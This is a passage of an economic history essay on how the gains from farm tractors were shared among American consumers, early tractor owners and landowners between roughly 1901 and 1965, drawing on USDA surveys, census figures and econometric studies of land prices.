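American households spent 42.5 percent of their budgets on food in 1901 and 13.1 percent in 2002–03, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Spending on food*. Housing had replaced food as the largest household expense in the bureau's surveys by 1960–61.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Food Consumption Per Capita and Food Expenditures* (2003) gives yearly figures for food as a share of after-tax income. The share was 23.9 percent in 1929 and, after a wartime dip, 23.8 percent in 1947. Tractors took over most of the work of horses in those 18 years. The share then fell to 19.5 percent in 1954, 17.4 percent in 1960 and 13.8 percent in 1970. It dropped as much in the 1960s, when the horses were nearly gone, as in the 1930s.

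Much of this decline would have happened even if food had never become cheaper. Steckel and White note that real output per person doubled between 1910 and 1954. With an income elasticity of 0.2, a family whose income doubles buys about 15 percent more food. If the price stays the same, the share of its income spent on food falls from 42.5 to 24.4 percent. That accounts for about 18 points of the 23-point drop between the 1901 survey and the 1954 figure, and leaves about 5 for cheaper food and everything else. The comparison is rough because the 1901 survey measured food as a share of spending, not income. Even government departments define food spending differently. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Consumption, Prices, and Expenditures, 1970-97*, its figures are lower than the Commerce Department's partly because they leave out pet food and ice.

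Food budgets also cover services such as cooking and serving. These accounted for much of what families spent on food away from home, which rose from 13.4 percent of their food spending in 1929 to 25.9 percent in 1970, according to the Census Bureau. *Innovation, Growth and Structural Change in American Agriculture* (Alston and Pardey, 2020) explains that richer Americans want only a little more food but much more of the services that come with it. Farmers received only 14.6 cents of each dollar consumers spent on food in 2017. Their share was larger when tractors were spreading, but even then a fall in farm prices reduced only part of the grocery bill. Food budgets may therefore understate how much cheaper the crops themselves became.

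### How much consumers could expect to get

Steckel and White describe the demand for food as quite unresponsive to income or price. Demand responds even less to the price farmers receive, which is only part of the shop price. Suppose that shoppers buy 5 percent more food when shop prices fall 10 percent, and that farm products make up 40 percent of the shop price. A 10 percent fall in farm prices then lowers shop prices by 4 percent, and people buy 2 percent more food. The elasticity of demand is therefore 0.5 with respect to shop prices and 0.2 with respect to farm prices.

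If the elasticity of demand at the farm gate was 0.2, the formula for dividing a fall in cost gives consumers 83 percent of the saving when the elasticity of supply is 1, and half when it is also 0.2. Because supply becomes more elastic over time, consumers should eventually have received most of the gain, at least where farmers sold mainly to American buyers and the government let prices fall.

From the 1930s the government often kept crop prices from falling. Stocks grew in the early 1950s because price supports kept crops off the market and exports had slumped after the Korean War. Steckel and White add $0.6 billion for these increased stocks, which were food that nobody ate that year. The food belongs in a social saving because it was part of the country's output, but consumers did not benefit from it at the time, and taxpayers had to pay to store it.

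### Separating the tractor from seed and fertilizer

Hybrid corn reached farms in Iowa in the early 1930s and covered the whole country by the 1960s. Synthetic fertilizers and pesticides spread mostly after the Second World War. Any of these could have lowered food prices even without tractors.

Pardey and Alston find that farm productivity grew 0.83 percent a year from 1910 to 1950 and 2.12 percent a year from 1950 to 1990. Tractors replaced horses mostly in the first period, when productivity in the rest of the private economy grew 1.93 percent a year, more than twice as fast as in farming. An industry's products normally become more expensive relative to other goods when its productivity grows more slowly, so there was little reason for food to become relatively cheaper before 1950. Tractors may have kept it from becoming more expensive. After 1950, productivity grew faster in farming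 than in the rest of the private economy, and real crop prices fell steadily.

The tractor may still have contributed substantially to the later surge. Pardey and Alston argue that farmers needed larger farms to get the full benefit of large machines, and that merging farms took decades. They estimate that farmers were leaving fastest around 1959, at least 20 years after the general-purpose tractor became standard. They also find that combines and balers spread faster after 1940. But they concede that the timing of adoption alone doesn't clearly match the surge, since tractors, hybrid corn and fertilizer all spread fastest before 1940 by their measure. Public spending on farm research doesn't explain the surge any better, because the stock of knowledge from that research grew more slowly in each successive period.

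Steckel and White calculate that supplying the population of 1954 with the crops of 1909, using horses and 1909 yields, would have taken 498 million acres. Raising yields to their 1954 level reduces that to 391 million, a saving of 107 million acres. Replacing horses saved about 100 million acres of feed crops. Measured by land saved, the tractor did nearly as much to expand the food supply as all the improvements in yields, some of which it had helped bring about.

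None of these studies isolates the tractor's effect on food prices. Olmstead and Rhode attribute a fall in farm prices to the freed land but don't estimate how large it was. The effect is hard to isolate because farmers everywhere sell into the same market. Gross could learn why tractors spread by comparing wheat counties with corn counties, but wheat sold for much the same price whether or not the grower's neighbors had tractors. Comparing crops might work better, since wheat growers bought tractors long before cotton growers did. The comparison would need to account for changes in the cotton trade, since American exports fell from 7.7 million bales in 1909 to 3.6 million in 1954 as foreign growers took more of the market.

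## Did the first tractor owners keep their profits?

Many of the first owners made no profit from their tractors. A tractor bought before the First World War often cost more to own than the horses it replaced, and by 1915 most owners west of the Mississippi with more than one season's experience thought it a bad investment. This departs from Cochrane's treadmill theory, in which early adopters cut their costs and earn extra money until their neighbors catch up. Later owners did better, and the ones who gained most seem to have used the machine to farm more land.

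### The owners of 1913

Yerkes and Mowry (1915), in *Farm Experience with the Tractor*, wrote to more than 13,000 tractor owners in the western states on behalf of USDA, and more than 2,000 sent back detailed reports. One question was whether a tractor was a good investment for a farmer in the area. Among owners who had used theirs for a single season, 62 percent said yes, compared with 43 percent of those in their second season, 40 percent in their third and 38.5 percent in their fourth.

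These were different owners answering at about the same time, so the decline doesn't show owners changing their minds. The newest machines were also better than the older ones. But nearly everyone who replied was still using a tractor. Yerkes and Mowry estimated that more than 400 farmers in Montana alone had given theirs up, compared with about 950 current owners in the state, and most of those 400 would presumably have said no.

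Bankers were even less impressed. Only 225 of the 1,711 who answered thought a tractor was a good investment for the average farmer. Many bankers had watched customers buy one on credit and then lose the farm to foreclosure, sometimes after a single failed crop.

The machines were expensive. A typical tractor in the survey cost around $2,500, and in North Dakota plows and other equipment added $600 to $750. Owners had hoped to sell their horses, but on 82 large farms that the researchers visited, 43 owners hadn't parted with any. North Dakota farmers who did sell some gave up animals worth less than half the price of the tractor.

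Many of these tractors had gone west to break prairie when there weren't enough horses for the job. The bankers agreed that this had benefited their communities by bringing new land into cultivation, and recognized that individual farmers had carried the risk and much of the expense. Horses often took over again once the sod was broken, so some of the earliest owners had in effect paid to open up land for people who would farm it more cheaply.

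### The arithmetic in Illinois

Opinion had changed by 1917 and 1918, when nine out of ten owners interviewed in Illinois said their tractor had paid off. Tractors were smaller and cheaper by then, and wartime feed prices had made horses expensive to keep. Handschin and colleagues surveyed 100 tractor farms in central Illinois in 1918, trying to reach every owner in the areas they chose, and their figures are less favorable.

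The average farm had kept 11.5 horses, about three times the national average, and the tractor replaced 2.4 of them. Keeping a horse cost $157 that year, so the farm saved about $373. Running a tractor cost $429, including interest and depreciation, which left the owner about $56 short. The tractor also saved about 16 days of a man's work in plowing and disking. That labor was worth $56 at 35 cents an hour for a ten-hour day, so the average owner just about broke even.

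Results varied widely around the averages. The 24 farms that made the best use of their machines each gave up four horses, which saved about $626 a year in upkeep and put them nearly $200 ahead. Some other farmers had been working so much land with each horse that they couldn't give up any.

The result also depended heavily on the price of feed. Between 1913 and 1916 a horse had cost only $87 to $96 a year to keep. At $96, replacing 2.4 horses would have saved $228, little more than half the cost of the tractor. This explains much of why owners were so much happier in 1918 than in 1913, and it meant a fall in grain prices could eliminate their advantage.

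Handschin and colleagues estimated the break-even point at around 240 acres of crops, but thought a skilled operator, or one with plenty of other work for the engine, could break even on fewer.

### Plowing for the neighbors

An owner whose farm was too small for a tractor could hire the machine out with a driver, which farmers called custom work. Custom work accounted for about 44 percent of the plowing done by gasoline tractors in the western United States and Canada between 1905 and 1909, according to Olmstead and Rhode's review of farm power surveys made in this period by USDA and the state experiment stations. In the surveys covering 1915 to 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some custom work, and owners with small farms were much more likely to offer it.

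Custom plowing rarely made tractor owners rich. Nearly half of the North Dakota owners who had tried it told Yerkes and Mowry that it didn't pay. Owners typically charged about $2 an acre for plowing and $3.70 for breaking sod. Those who made money charged much the same as those who lost it, but they had fewer breakdowns and smaller repair bills. Yerkes and Mowry concluded that the rates were close to the average cost of the work, and they suspected that few farmers counted interest and depreciation. If so, competition had already taken the profit out of custom plowing by 1913, when there were only about 13,000 tractors in the region.

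In central Illinois, 14 of the 100 owners did custom work with the tractor's belt, such as threshing and filling silos, for an average of 20 days a year. Most thought the margin was too thin to justify leaving their own farms. Later, many potential customers had their own tractors. *Tractor and Horse Power in the Wheat Area of South Dakota* describes a 1930 study in Potter County in which the smaller tractors averaged one day of custom work a year and the larger ones five.

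The neighbors may have gained more than the owners did. A farmer who paid $2 an acre got the use of a tractor without buying one, maintaining it or bearing the loss as it fell in value. By 1940 almost a quarter of American farms had no tractor, horse or mule, and Olmstead and Rhode think this was partly because of the growth of contractors who did the work for them.

### More land

In a 1916 Illinois survey cited by Olmstead and Rhode, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had taken on more land, an average of 120 acres each. In the Dakotas, 44 percent of tractor buyers had taken on more land, an average of 139 acres each. Olmstead and Rhode cite several other surveys with similar results, including Tolley and Reynoldson's *The cost and utilization of power on farms where tractors are owned* (1921), which covered 286 farms in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois.

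Extra land could easily matter more than the saving on horses. If an Illinois farmer added 120 acres, each extra acre had to earn only $3.57 a year, after rent, seed and other expenses, to cover the tractor's entire annual cost of $429.

Olmstead and Rhode explain the logic using the work of Alexander Chayanov, a Russian economist who studied peasant farms. A family that can't easily hire help can plant only as much as it can manage in its busiest weeks. A machine that speeds up the work in those weeks lets the family plant more and keeps its members better employed for the rest of the year. The family's income can then rise even if the machine makes each acre more expensive to work.

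The argument holds only if tractors helped in the weeks that limited how much a farm could do, and on corn farms they often didn't. Handschin and colleagues found that horses were busiest in April and May, when farmers plowed and planted, but people were busiest in June and July, when they cultivated corn, made hay and cut grain. The tractors of 1918 did little of this summer work. Only three of the 100 central Illinois farmers had added land, and one had cut back.

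That is hard to reconcile with the 1916 survey, partly because the one-third figure covers only owners who were pleased with their machines. The share among all buyers was presumably lower. Expansion was probably a common way to profit from a tractor on Plains wheat farms, but much less common in the Corn Belt until general-purpose tractors arrived.

Owners who did expand needed someone else to give up land, so farmers as a group could not all gain this way.

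### Which came first, the big farm or the tractor?

Large farms were more likely to buy tractors, and tractors encouraged farms to grow. A simple comparison of farm size with tractor ownership mixes the two effects. Olmstead and Rhode try to separate them with a pair of equations, which they estimate from data on the 48 states in eight years between 1920 and 1959:

size = *a* × adoption + land rent + date of settlement + shared factors

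adoption = *b* × size + cost of a tractor + price of gasoline + shared factors

Each factor on the right has its own estimated weight. Size is the logarithm of harvested cropland per farm. Adoption is the logarithm of the odds, which are the number of farms with a tractor divided by the number without. If 20 farms in 100 have one, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Land rent, the yearly cost of a tractor and the price of gasoline are measured relative to farm wages. The shared factors are the region, the year and the proportion of cropland in small grains such as wheat and oats.

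The method relies on factors that appear in only one equation. The date when a state was settled helps explain how big its farms are, but has no obvious effect of its own on whether farmers buy tractors. If states with larger farms because of their settlement date also have more tractors, farm size is probably the cause. Similarly, the cost of a tractor should affect farm size mainly by changing how many farmers buy one.

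The estimate of *b* is 0.80, so 10 percent more cropland per farm raises the odds of owning a tractor by about 8 percent. In a state where a quarter of farms have a tractor, the share would rise to about 26.5 percent. The estimate of *a* is 0.24, so if the share of farms with tractors rises from 20 to 40 percent, the average farm grows by about 27 percent. Both estimates are statistically significant.

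Growth in cropland per farm explains only about 8 percent of the rise in tractor adoption between 1920 and 1960. The falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages explains another 22 percent. Most of the rest comes from changes that affected the whole country at once, which Olmstead and Rhode link to better tractors and wider knowledge of them.

The effect of tractors on farm size is harder to take literally. An estimate of 0.24 implies that the spread of tractors alone would have almost tripled cropland per farm over the period, but the actual increase was about half. The equations account for the difference with an unexplained reduction in farm size of more than half by 1959. The assumption about tractor costs also has a weakness. High farm wages make tractors cheap by comparison, but they also tend to come with good jobs elsewhere, which can persuade small farmers to sell up whether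 or not anyone nearby owns a tractor. The conclusion that tractors and larger farms encouraged each other is safer than the exact numbers.

None of this measures anyone's profit. If a third of the farmers in a state sell out to their neighbors, average farm size rises by the same amount whether the buyers were the first in the county to own a tractor or the last, and whether they made money on the land or overpaid for it. Olmstead and Rhode acknowledge that state averages give a poor picture of individual decisions and say they know of no comprehensive data on individual farmers.

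### How an early lead wore away

Early tractors didn't last long. The Ohio Agricultural Experiment Station's *The Tractor on Ohio Farms* (1925) followed farmers who had bought tractors in about 1918 and 1919. Of the 62 machines tracked, half were still working for the same owner in their fifth year. Any lead these buyers had gained over neighbors without tractors was hard to keep, because within about six years they usually had to buy a replacement from the same selection available to everyone else.

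By then tractors were much cheaper. The study has resale or trade-in prices for 29 Ohio owners, who had paid $875 on average and got $342 back. In 1922 many of the same makes sold new for $400 to $460. If a tractor lasted six years and interest was 6 percent, as the study assumed, a farmer who had paid $875 bore about $90 a year more in depreciation and interest than a neighbor who waited and paid $425. Later tractors were also better. Those bought in 1920 and 1921 needed $12 of repairs a year, compared with $43 for those bought in 1918 and 1919, though some of that gap is due to age.

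The prices farmers received for their crops fell by about 40 percent between 1919 and 1922, which made things worse for anyone in debt. A farmer who paid cash for a tractor out of the 1919 harvest gave up perhaps a fifth more grain than a 1922 buyer did, while one who borrowed the money and was still paying it back in 1922 needed about twice as much grain as the 1922 buyer.

Farmers without tractors paid less for power as horses and feed fell in price. Olmstead and Rhode report that horse prices halved between 1920 and 1925 even in the states from Kentucky down to Alabama and Mississippi, where only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor. The general slump in farm prices must account for part of that drop, but some of the tractor's benefit went to people who still farmed with animals.

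### The case for a lasting advantage

Large farms with good credit may have escaped much of this. They could spread the cost of a machine over more acres and afford to replace it when a better one came out. The table shows what North Dakota farmers who had used a tractor for two seasons told Yerkes and Mowry.

| Size of farm (acres) | Called the tractor a good investment | Did custom work | Price of tractor per acre of farm |
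|---|---|---|---|
| 161–320 | 10% | 79% | $7.62 |
| 321–480 | 31% | 85% | $5.89 |
| 481–640 | 22% | 65% | $4.14 |
| 641–1,000 | 40% | 79% | $3.05 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 40% | 46% | $1.93 |

The cost per acre was four times as high on the smallest farms as on the largest. Even on the largest farms, most owners were disappointed, so size reduced the chance of losing money on an early tractor but did not make it a good investment. Large farms' advantage probably grew as machines improved. In Potter County in 1930, farms with two tractors averaged 710 acres of crops, almost 75 percent more than farms with one. The farms with two tractors may well have been larger to begin with, in which case the tractor added to an advantage they already had.

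Limited credit could protect early tractor owners' advantage for longer than farm size alone. If neighbors with enough land to justify a tractor can't borrow the money for one, existing owners face less competition. The historian Sally Clarke, whose explanation of the Corn Belt's slow start Gross disputes, calculated for each county in Illinois and Iowa how large a farm had to be before a tractor was cheaper than horses. In 1929 far more farms exceeded that size than had a tractor, according to the summary of her work in *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s* (Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen, 2005).

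Clarke's explanation was risk as well as interest rates. Horses ate what the farm grew, so they cost little cash even in a bad year. A tractor owner had to buy fuel, and often make loan payments, however low the price of corn fell. The New Deal reduced this risk by supporting crop prices, paying farmers to cut production and lending to them on easier terms. Government-backed banks offered mortgages of up to 75 percent of a farm's normal value rather than its Depression value. Their share of all farm mortgage debt rose from one seventh to two sevenths between 1933 and 1936.

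Fishback and colleagues test the idea by comparing federal spending in each county with the growth in tractor ownership there between 1930 and 1940. Their statistical methods are meant to allow for the possibility that the money went to places where farmers were about to mechanize anyway. Farm loans, payments for cutting production, and public works and relief spending all appear to have increased tractor buying, though the evidence is weaker for the production payments. Relief jobs could have had this effect by giving farmhands other work, which made farm labor harder to find.

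If loans helped more farmers buy tractors, then a shortage of credit had been holding some of them back, and existing owners had enjoyed some protection from competition until the mid-1930s. But White objects that tractors improved so much in the 1930s that smaller farms could use them profitably, which would have closed part of Clarke's gap without federal help. Tractors were also easier to finance than horses in some ways, which also weakens the argument. Olmstead and Rhode note that manufacturers lent to their customers, and that horse dealers complained that local banks accepted tractors as security but refused horses.

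### Did the farmers who waited make a mistake?

The early buyers' advantage depends on how much other farmers lost by waiting. Manuelli and Seshadri (2013), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that they lost little. They build a model in which farmers can easily rent any machine, animal or field and always choose the cheapest combination. They then use actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960 to predict how many tractors farmers would use. The prediction follows the real number closely, even though the model doesn't assume that credit problems or ignorance slowed adoption.

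In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, tractors spread mainly because wages rose and tractors improved. Horses needed more labor than tractors, so they remained competitive until wages rose. Real farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and doubled in the 1940s. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. Manuelli and Seshadri's index of what an average tractor could do more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Without that improvement, the model predicts far fewer tractors than there actually were.

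They also find that the fall in horse prices, which Olmstead and Rhode emphasize, made almost no difference to tractor adoption. But most of the cost of keeping a horse was feed rather than the purchase price, and Olmstead and Rhode's argument also covers cheaper feed, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks.

The model's close match is less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri choose some of its settings to reproduce the ratio of tractors to farm output in 1910 and 1960. Only the path between those years tests the model. The match also relies on treating tractor work and horse work as close substitutes throughout. When Manuelli and Seshadri make the two kinds of work weaker substitutes, the model predicts far too few tractors. In 1920, though, a tractor on a corn farm could plow but not cultivate, so it was a poor substitute for horses for much of the year.

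The model can't show whether the first owners did well. It assumes that doubling every input doubles the crop and that farmers compete freely for everything they use, so farmers are left with no profit. Any gain beyond what they pay for machines, animals and labor shows up in the price of land. The model does suggest that waiting until the 1940s could have been sensible. If so, early buyers could have made only modest profits for most of the period.

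### Records that follow the same farms

The Ohio study comes closest to a direct test. The researchers collected each farm's receipts, expenses, livestock and crops for a year before the tractor arrived and for up to four years afterward. But they recruited only farmers who had bought tractors, so there is no comparison group of similar farms still using horses. The year before purchase was also 1918, near the peak of wartime prices, and the later years included the price collapse, so a farm's income could have fallen over that time with or without a tractor.

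Illinois farmers kept longer records. Mosher and Case's *Farm Practices and Their Effects on Farm Earnings* drew on ten years of accounts from members of a Farm Bureau management service. Researchers could measure how long an early buyer's lead in earnings lasted by matching accounts like these with the dates when each farm and its neighbors bought tractors. No published study seems to have done this for the first tractor buyers.

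## Did landowners capture the gain?

Between 1910 and 1960, while tractors replaced horses, the average price of an acre of American farmland barely changed after inflation. It fell by almost half by the late 1930s and then recovered. An owner who held land throughout made almost no real capital gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition passes farmers' savings on to landowners. But owners gained substantially after 1940, and some economists credit new farm technology, helped by government price supports.

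### Why a tractor can lower rents

A modest change in crop prices can cause a large change in land rent. The acre of corn from earlier sells for $25 and costs $19 to grow, leaving $6 in rent. If a tractor cuts the cost to $16 and the price of corn stays the same, farmers competing for the field will bid the rent up to $9. A 12 percent fall in the price of corn would bring the rent back to $6, and a 20 percent fall would lower it to $4.

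Tractors lowered the cost of growing crops. They also lowered crop prices, because land that had fed horses now grew crops for sale. An owner who no longer had to feed a team had more crops to sell or more land to rent out, but so did other owners. Those whose land was too steep or broken for a tractor probably did worst, since they got the lower crop price without the lower cost.

### Fifty years of land prices

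The table gives the average price of an acre of farmland, including buildings. The figures up to 1935 come from the census. The later ones are USDA estimates, which *Factors Affecting Farmland Values in the United States* (Reynolds and Timmons, 1969) used to study the postwar rise. The last column adjusts the prices for inflation with the consumer price index. The official index starts in 1913, so the 1910 adjustment relies on an estimate.

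| Year | Price of an acre | In 1965 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | $39.60 | $134 |
| 1920 | $69.38 | $109 |
| 1930 | $48.54 | $92 |
| 1935 | $31.16 | $72 |
| 1940 | $31.71 | $71 |
| 1945 | $47.20 | $83 |
| 1950 | $64.94 | $85 |
| 1955 | $85.32 | $101 |
| 1960 | $116.48 | $124 |
| 1965 | $145.75 | $146 |

The area in farms grew by more than a quarter between 1910 and 1959. Much of the new land was dry western range, which lowered the average, so the price of a typical Iowa cornfield did better than the table suggests. Still, land lost real value throughout the years when farmers bought their first million and a half tractors.

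Land in tractor country lost about as much value as land elsewhere. Wheat growers mechanized early, yet the price of an acre in Kansas fell 52 percent, from $62 in 1920 to $30 in 1940, according to AgManager.info, a Kansas State University farm management website. Nationwide, the price fell 54 percent.

Rents are harder to follow because many landlords took a share of the crop instead of cash. Iden's *Farmland Values Reexplored* calculates what a landlord would have earned on Illinois grain farms under the usual lease, in which the owner received half the crop and paid for upkeep and half the seed, fertilizer and pesticide. In 1965 dollars, the landlord cleared about $11 an acre in 1940, $32 in 1947 and $15 in 1959. The land was worth $281, $291 and $426 an acre in the same years. By 1959, landlords' income had fallen by about half from its postwar peak, while land prices had risen nearly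 50 percent.

Cash rents also trailed land prices. Cash tenants paid $2.88 an acre in 1950 and $3.82 in 1959, according to USDA's *Farm Labor, Use of Fertilizer, Farm Expenditures, and Cash Rent*. After inflation, their rents rose about 10 percent, while the value of the land they rented rose nearly 50 percent. The number of cash tenants halved over that period, so the two averages cover rather different farms.

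### The boom of 1920

The price of an acre of farmland rose 75 percent between 1910 and 1920, but tractors had little to do with it, since fewer than 4 percent of farms had one in 1920. World War I had cut European harvests and driven up the price of grain, and buyers expected Europe to take years to recover. *The Anatomy of a Credit Crisis* (Rajan and Ramcharan, 2012) shows that easy borrowing pushed land prices up further.

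Rajan and Ramcharan compare counties, because farmers at the time borrowed mostly from nearby banks. Within a state, land prices were 41 percent higher in a county with many banks (the 75th percentile) than in one with few (the 25th). They call this an upper bound. When they allow for rainfall, crop income, population and other differences, the estimate shrinks to around 15 percent. They use differences in banking regulation to check that banks raised land prices and did not simply open where land was already valuable. They also examine whether credit raised yields, added machinery or brought new land into use, and find that it mainly increased debt.

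A buyer often put down only 10 percent, borrowed half the price from a bank and covered the rest with a second mortgage, sometimes from the seller. Most loans required only interest until they fell due. Someone who bought an average acre this way in 1920 owed about $62 on it. If the buyer had repaid none of that by 1930, the debt exceeded the land's value, which had fallen below $49. Sales records show that prices fell 43 percent over the 1920s, a steeper drop than in the census, which relied on owners' estimates.

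Land prices had risen further in counties with more banks, but prices there also fell further, and those counties lost more banks. Their land prices were still unusually low decades later. Those who came out ahead had sold for cash near the peak. Sellers who had lent the buyer part of the price could lose some of it. Even in July 1946, after a second wartime boom, land prices were 14 percent below their 1920 peak before adjusting for inflation, according to USDA's *The Farm Real Estate Situation, 1945-46*.

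### What price supports changed

From 1933 the federal government tried to keep crop prices from falling by lending against crops, storing surpluses and limiting how much land farmers planted. At a support price, the government buys whatever consumers leave. This makes the elasticity of demand very large in the formula for dividing a fall in cost, so the consumers' share shrinks toward zero. For the same reason, crops grown on land that once fed horses can't lower the price.

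When crop prices hold steady, farmers keep the whole saving at first, but they still compete for land. Herdt and Cochrane (1966), in *Farm Land Prices and Farm Technological Advance*, argue that a farmer who expects a new technique to raise income and can count on the crop's price will bid for more land. They conclude that the gain goes to the farm's owner rather than its operator.

They tested the argument on national data for 1913 to 1962 with a pair of equations, which Widdows, Doll and Velde (1982), in *Four Econometric Models of the U.S. Farmland Market*, set out in full:

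farms offered for sale = price of land + interest rate + unemployment + land in farms

farms wanted = price of land + interest rate + farm productivity + crop prices relative to farmers' costs + urban land + general price level

The price of land adjusts until the amount owners want to sell equals the amount buyers want to buy. High unemployment, for example, should discourage owners from selling their farms, because they would struggle to find other work. A USDA productivity index serves as a proxy for new technology.

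In Herdt and Cochrane's first estimates, higher land prices seemed to bring fewer farms onto the market, and higher productivity seemed to make land cheaper. They corrected the supply result by replacing land in farms with the number of farms. They blamed the productivity result on urban land, which had grown over the same years as productivity, so the equation could not separate their effects. With urban land removed, each extra point on the productivity index was associated with an increase of about $1.70 in the price of an acre, and they judged technology "decisively the most important" influence on demand. Removing urban land was reasonable, but the main finding depends on that change, which they made after the first version had given the opposite result.

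### The same equations in other years

Widdows and colleagues reran this model and three others with newer data and over shorter periods, and none of the four held up. The table shows the estimated effect of one point of productivity on the price of an acre, using Herdt and Cochrane's preferred demand equation. The standard error measures how uncertain each estimate is. If an estimate is smaller than about twice its standard error, the true effect could easily be zero.

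| Years | Effect on the price of an acre | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1913–62 (original) | $1.70 | $0.32 |
| 1937–52 | $0.49 | $0.37 |
| 1950–65 | $2.44 | $0.25 |
| 1963–78 | $1.83 | $1.81 |
| 1937–78 | −$1.08 | $0.56 |

The evidence strongly supports the theory that landowners captured the gain only for 1950 to 1965. The estimate for those years is almost the same when urban land is added back to the equation. The theory should also work best in that period, because there were price supports and large surpluses. But the period has just sixteen yearly observations, and productivity and land prices both rose through nearly all of it, as did many other things. Over the full period from 1937 to 1978, the estimated effect of productivity on land prices changes sign.

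Lee (1980), in *Farm Technological Change and Farm Land Prices*, objects that Herdt and Cochrane reasoned intuitively and never derived how a given technique changes the value of land, a gap that better data wouldn't close. A single productivity index treats every technique alike, but some make an extra acre worth more to a farmer and others, such as fertilizer, can substitute for land. Lee found that new methods on Japanese rice farms favored land slightly in the late 1950s and worked strongly against it for much of the 1960s. The American index mixes tractors with hybrid seed, fertilizer and everything else, so even the good result for 1950–65 doesn't show the effect of tractors alone.

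Reynolds and Timmons come a little closer to measuring the tractor's effect, because they use hours of labor per acre as their measure of technology, and tractors mainly saved labor. From 1933 to 1965, 10 percent less labor per acre was associated with 5.1 percent higher land prices. Taken literally, this means that halving the labor on an acre would raise its price by about 40 percent. But their model, which predicts how many farms will change hands and uses that to predict land prices, also failed in the re-test. Several of its estimates changed sign, including those for interest rates and government payments.

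Widdows and colleagues recommend studying local land markets, where soils and farming are alike, instead of the national average. For the country as a whole, the evidence supports only a looser claim, that land prices follow what people expect land to earn. Alston (1986), in *An Analysis of Growth of U.S. Farmland Prices, 1963–82*, found that growth in net rents explained most of the real rise in land prices over that period, and that inflation explained little. The 1950s fit this claim less well, because between 1947–49 and 1957–61 the price of land rose on all 20 types of farm that Iden studied, while the cash return per acre rose on only five.

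### How much of a government payment reached the owner

Economists have better evidence on how support programs affected land values than on how technology did, partly because programs often tied the benefit to a particular field. To limit surpluses, the government gave each farm an allotment, the right to grow a set number of acres of a crop, and the allotment went with the land when the farm was sold. Reynolds and Timmons cite estimates from North Carolina farm sales that value an acre's allotment at $463 for cotton, $669 for peanuts and $1,139 for tobacco. By Iden's figures, land on small tobacco farms in the state's Coastal Plain averaged about $200 an acre in 1957–61, so the right to grow an acre of tobacco was worth more than five acres of land. Comparing farms in one market is much more reliable than comparing national averages from year to year.

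Acreage controls helped landowners by keeping crop prices up and by making land with permission to plant more scarce, as *An Assessment of the Effect on Land Values* points out.

The government also paid farmers directly to leave land idle. Reynolds and Timmons estimate that an extra dollar an acre in these payments raised the price of an acre by about $12, and an extra dollar in conservation payments raised it by about $7.50. At a 5 percent return, a permanent dollar a year would add $20, so $12 is consistent with owners getting most of the money, or with buyers doubting that the payments would last. Reynolds and Timmons also estimate that all government payments, which averaged $2.13 an acre in 1965, accounted for about a tenth of the price of land. That share is a rough guess, given how the model behaved later.

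Owners seem to get less from modern subsidies. Alston (2017), in *Reflections on Agricultural R&D, Productivity, and the Data Constraint*, estimates that of each dollar the government spent in 2006, farmers received about 50 cents, landlords 25 and consumers 20, with 5 cents wasted. Kirwan (2009), in *The Incidence of U.S. Agricultural Subsidies on Farmland Rental Rates*, compared rents on individual farms as their subsidies changed in the 1990s, and also found that about a quarter of each extra subsidy dollar went into higher rent. In theory, landlords would get much more if farmers competed fully for land. Rents may adjust slowly to subsidies, and a landlord with only one or two possible tenants nearby can't rely on competing bids to raise the rent.

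### Owners, tenants and people who sold

Farmers who owned their land, and many absentee landlords, collected any rise in its value without having to do anything, mostly as a higher sale price. In the ten states examined in *A Comparison of Cash Rents and Land Values* (Doll and Widdows, 1982), land values rose between 2.8 and 7.9 percent a year faster than living costs in nearby cities from 1960 to 1970. Rents didn't keep up with land values over the next decade. One explanation Doll and Widdows suggest is that landlords judged the rent against what they had paid for the farm, so a rent that was low for the land's current price still looked like a good return.

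Tenants with tractors kept some of what the machines saved them until rents caught up. But they had no land to sell when they stopped farming, and when their leases ran out, they had to bid against neighbors who wanted the same fields. The number of cash tenants fell from 514,000 in 1940 to 105,000 in 1959, as some bought farms and many more left farming.

The share of farm operators who were Black fell from 14 percent in 1920 to 4 percent in 1969. Hutchins and De Marinis (2025), in *King and Cochrane*, link the fall to discrimination in policies on land, education and financial help. Many Black farmers had therefore left farming before or during the years when owning land paid best.

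Owning a tractor gave farmers a reason to bid high for neighboring land. Suppose the $16 it costs to grow the acre of corn includes $5 for owning the tractor and for hours the farmer has to spare. Working another acre next door would then cost only $11 more, and the farmer could pay up to $14 in rent for it, compared with the $9 that the average acre supports. Rossmiller, in a thesis on farm real estate prices, defended such bids as economically sound. Iden reports that purchases to enlarge an existing farm made up 26 percent of farmland sales in 1950–54 and 45 percent in 1960. The share was even higher in the wheat areas and the Corn Belt, where farming was most mechanized.

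Part of the large farm's advantage therefore went to the small farmer next door who sold out. An owner who quit farming in 1958 could sell the land for a good price, but a tenant had no land to sell. The buyer paid in advance for the savings the tractor would bring, often with borrowed money. Farm mortgage debt rose from $4.33 an acre in 1945 to $16.36 in 1965.

*The Treadmill Revisited* (Levins and Cochrane 1996) revised the original treadmill theory so that landowners are the ones who gain. This version fits the 1950s and 1960s much better than the interwar years, when no support program kept larger harvests from lowering prices.

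### How large the owners' share could have been

Reynolds and Timmons put the total value of farmland at $33.6 billion in 1940 and $159.4 billion in 1965. Adjusted for inflation, the increase is about $84 billion in 1965 dollars. At a 5 percent return, that increase is worth $4.2 billion a year to landowners. A social saving from the tractor of 3 to 7 percent of national output in 1954 comes to between $13 billion and $30 billion a year in 1965 dollars. If the tractor had caused the whole rise in land values after 1940, landowners would have received between a seventh and a third of the gain.

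The tractor can't account for all of the rise in farmland values after 1940. Part of it was recovery from the Depression, and government payments, better seed and the spread of towns into farmland also contributed. Most of the increase disappears if the comparison starts in 1910 instead.

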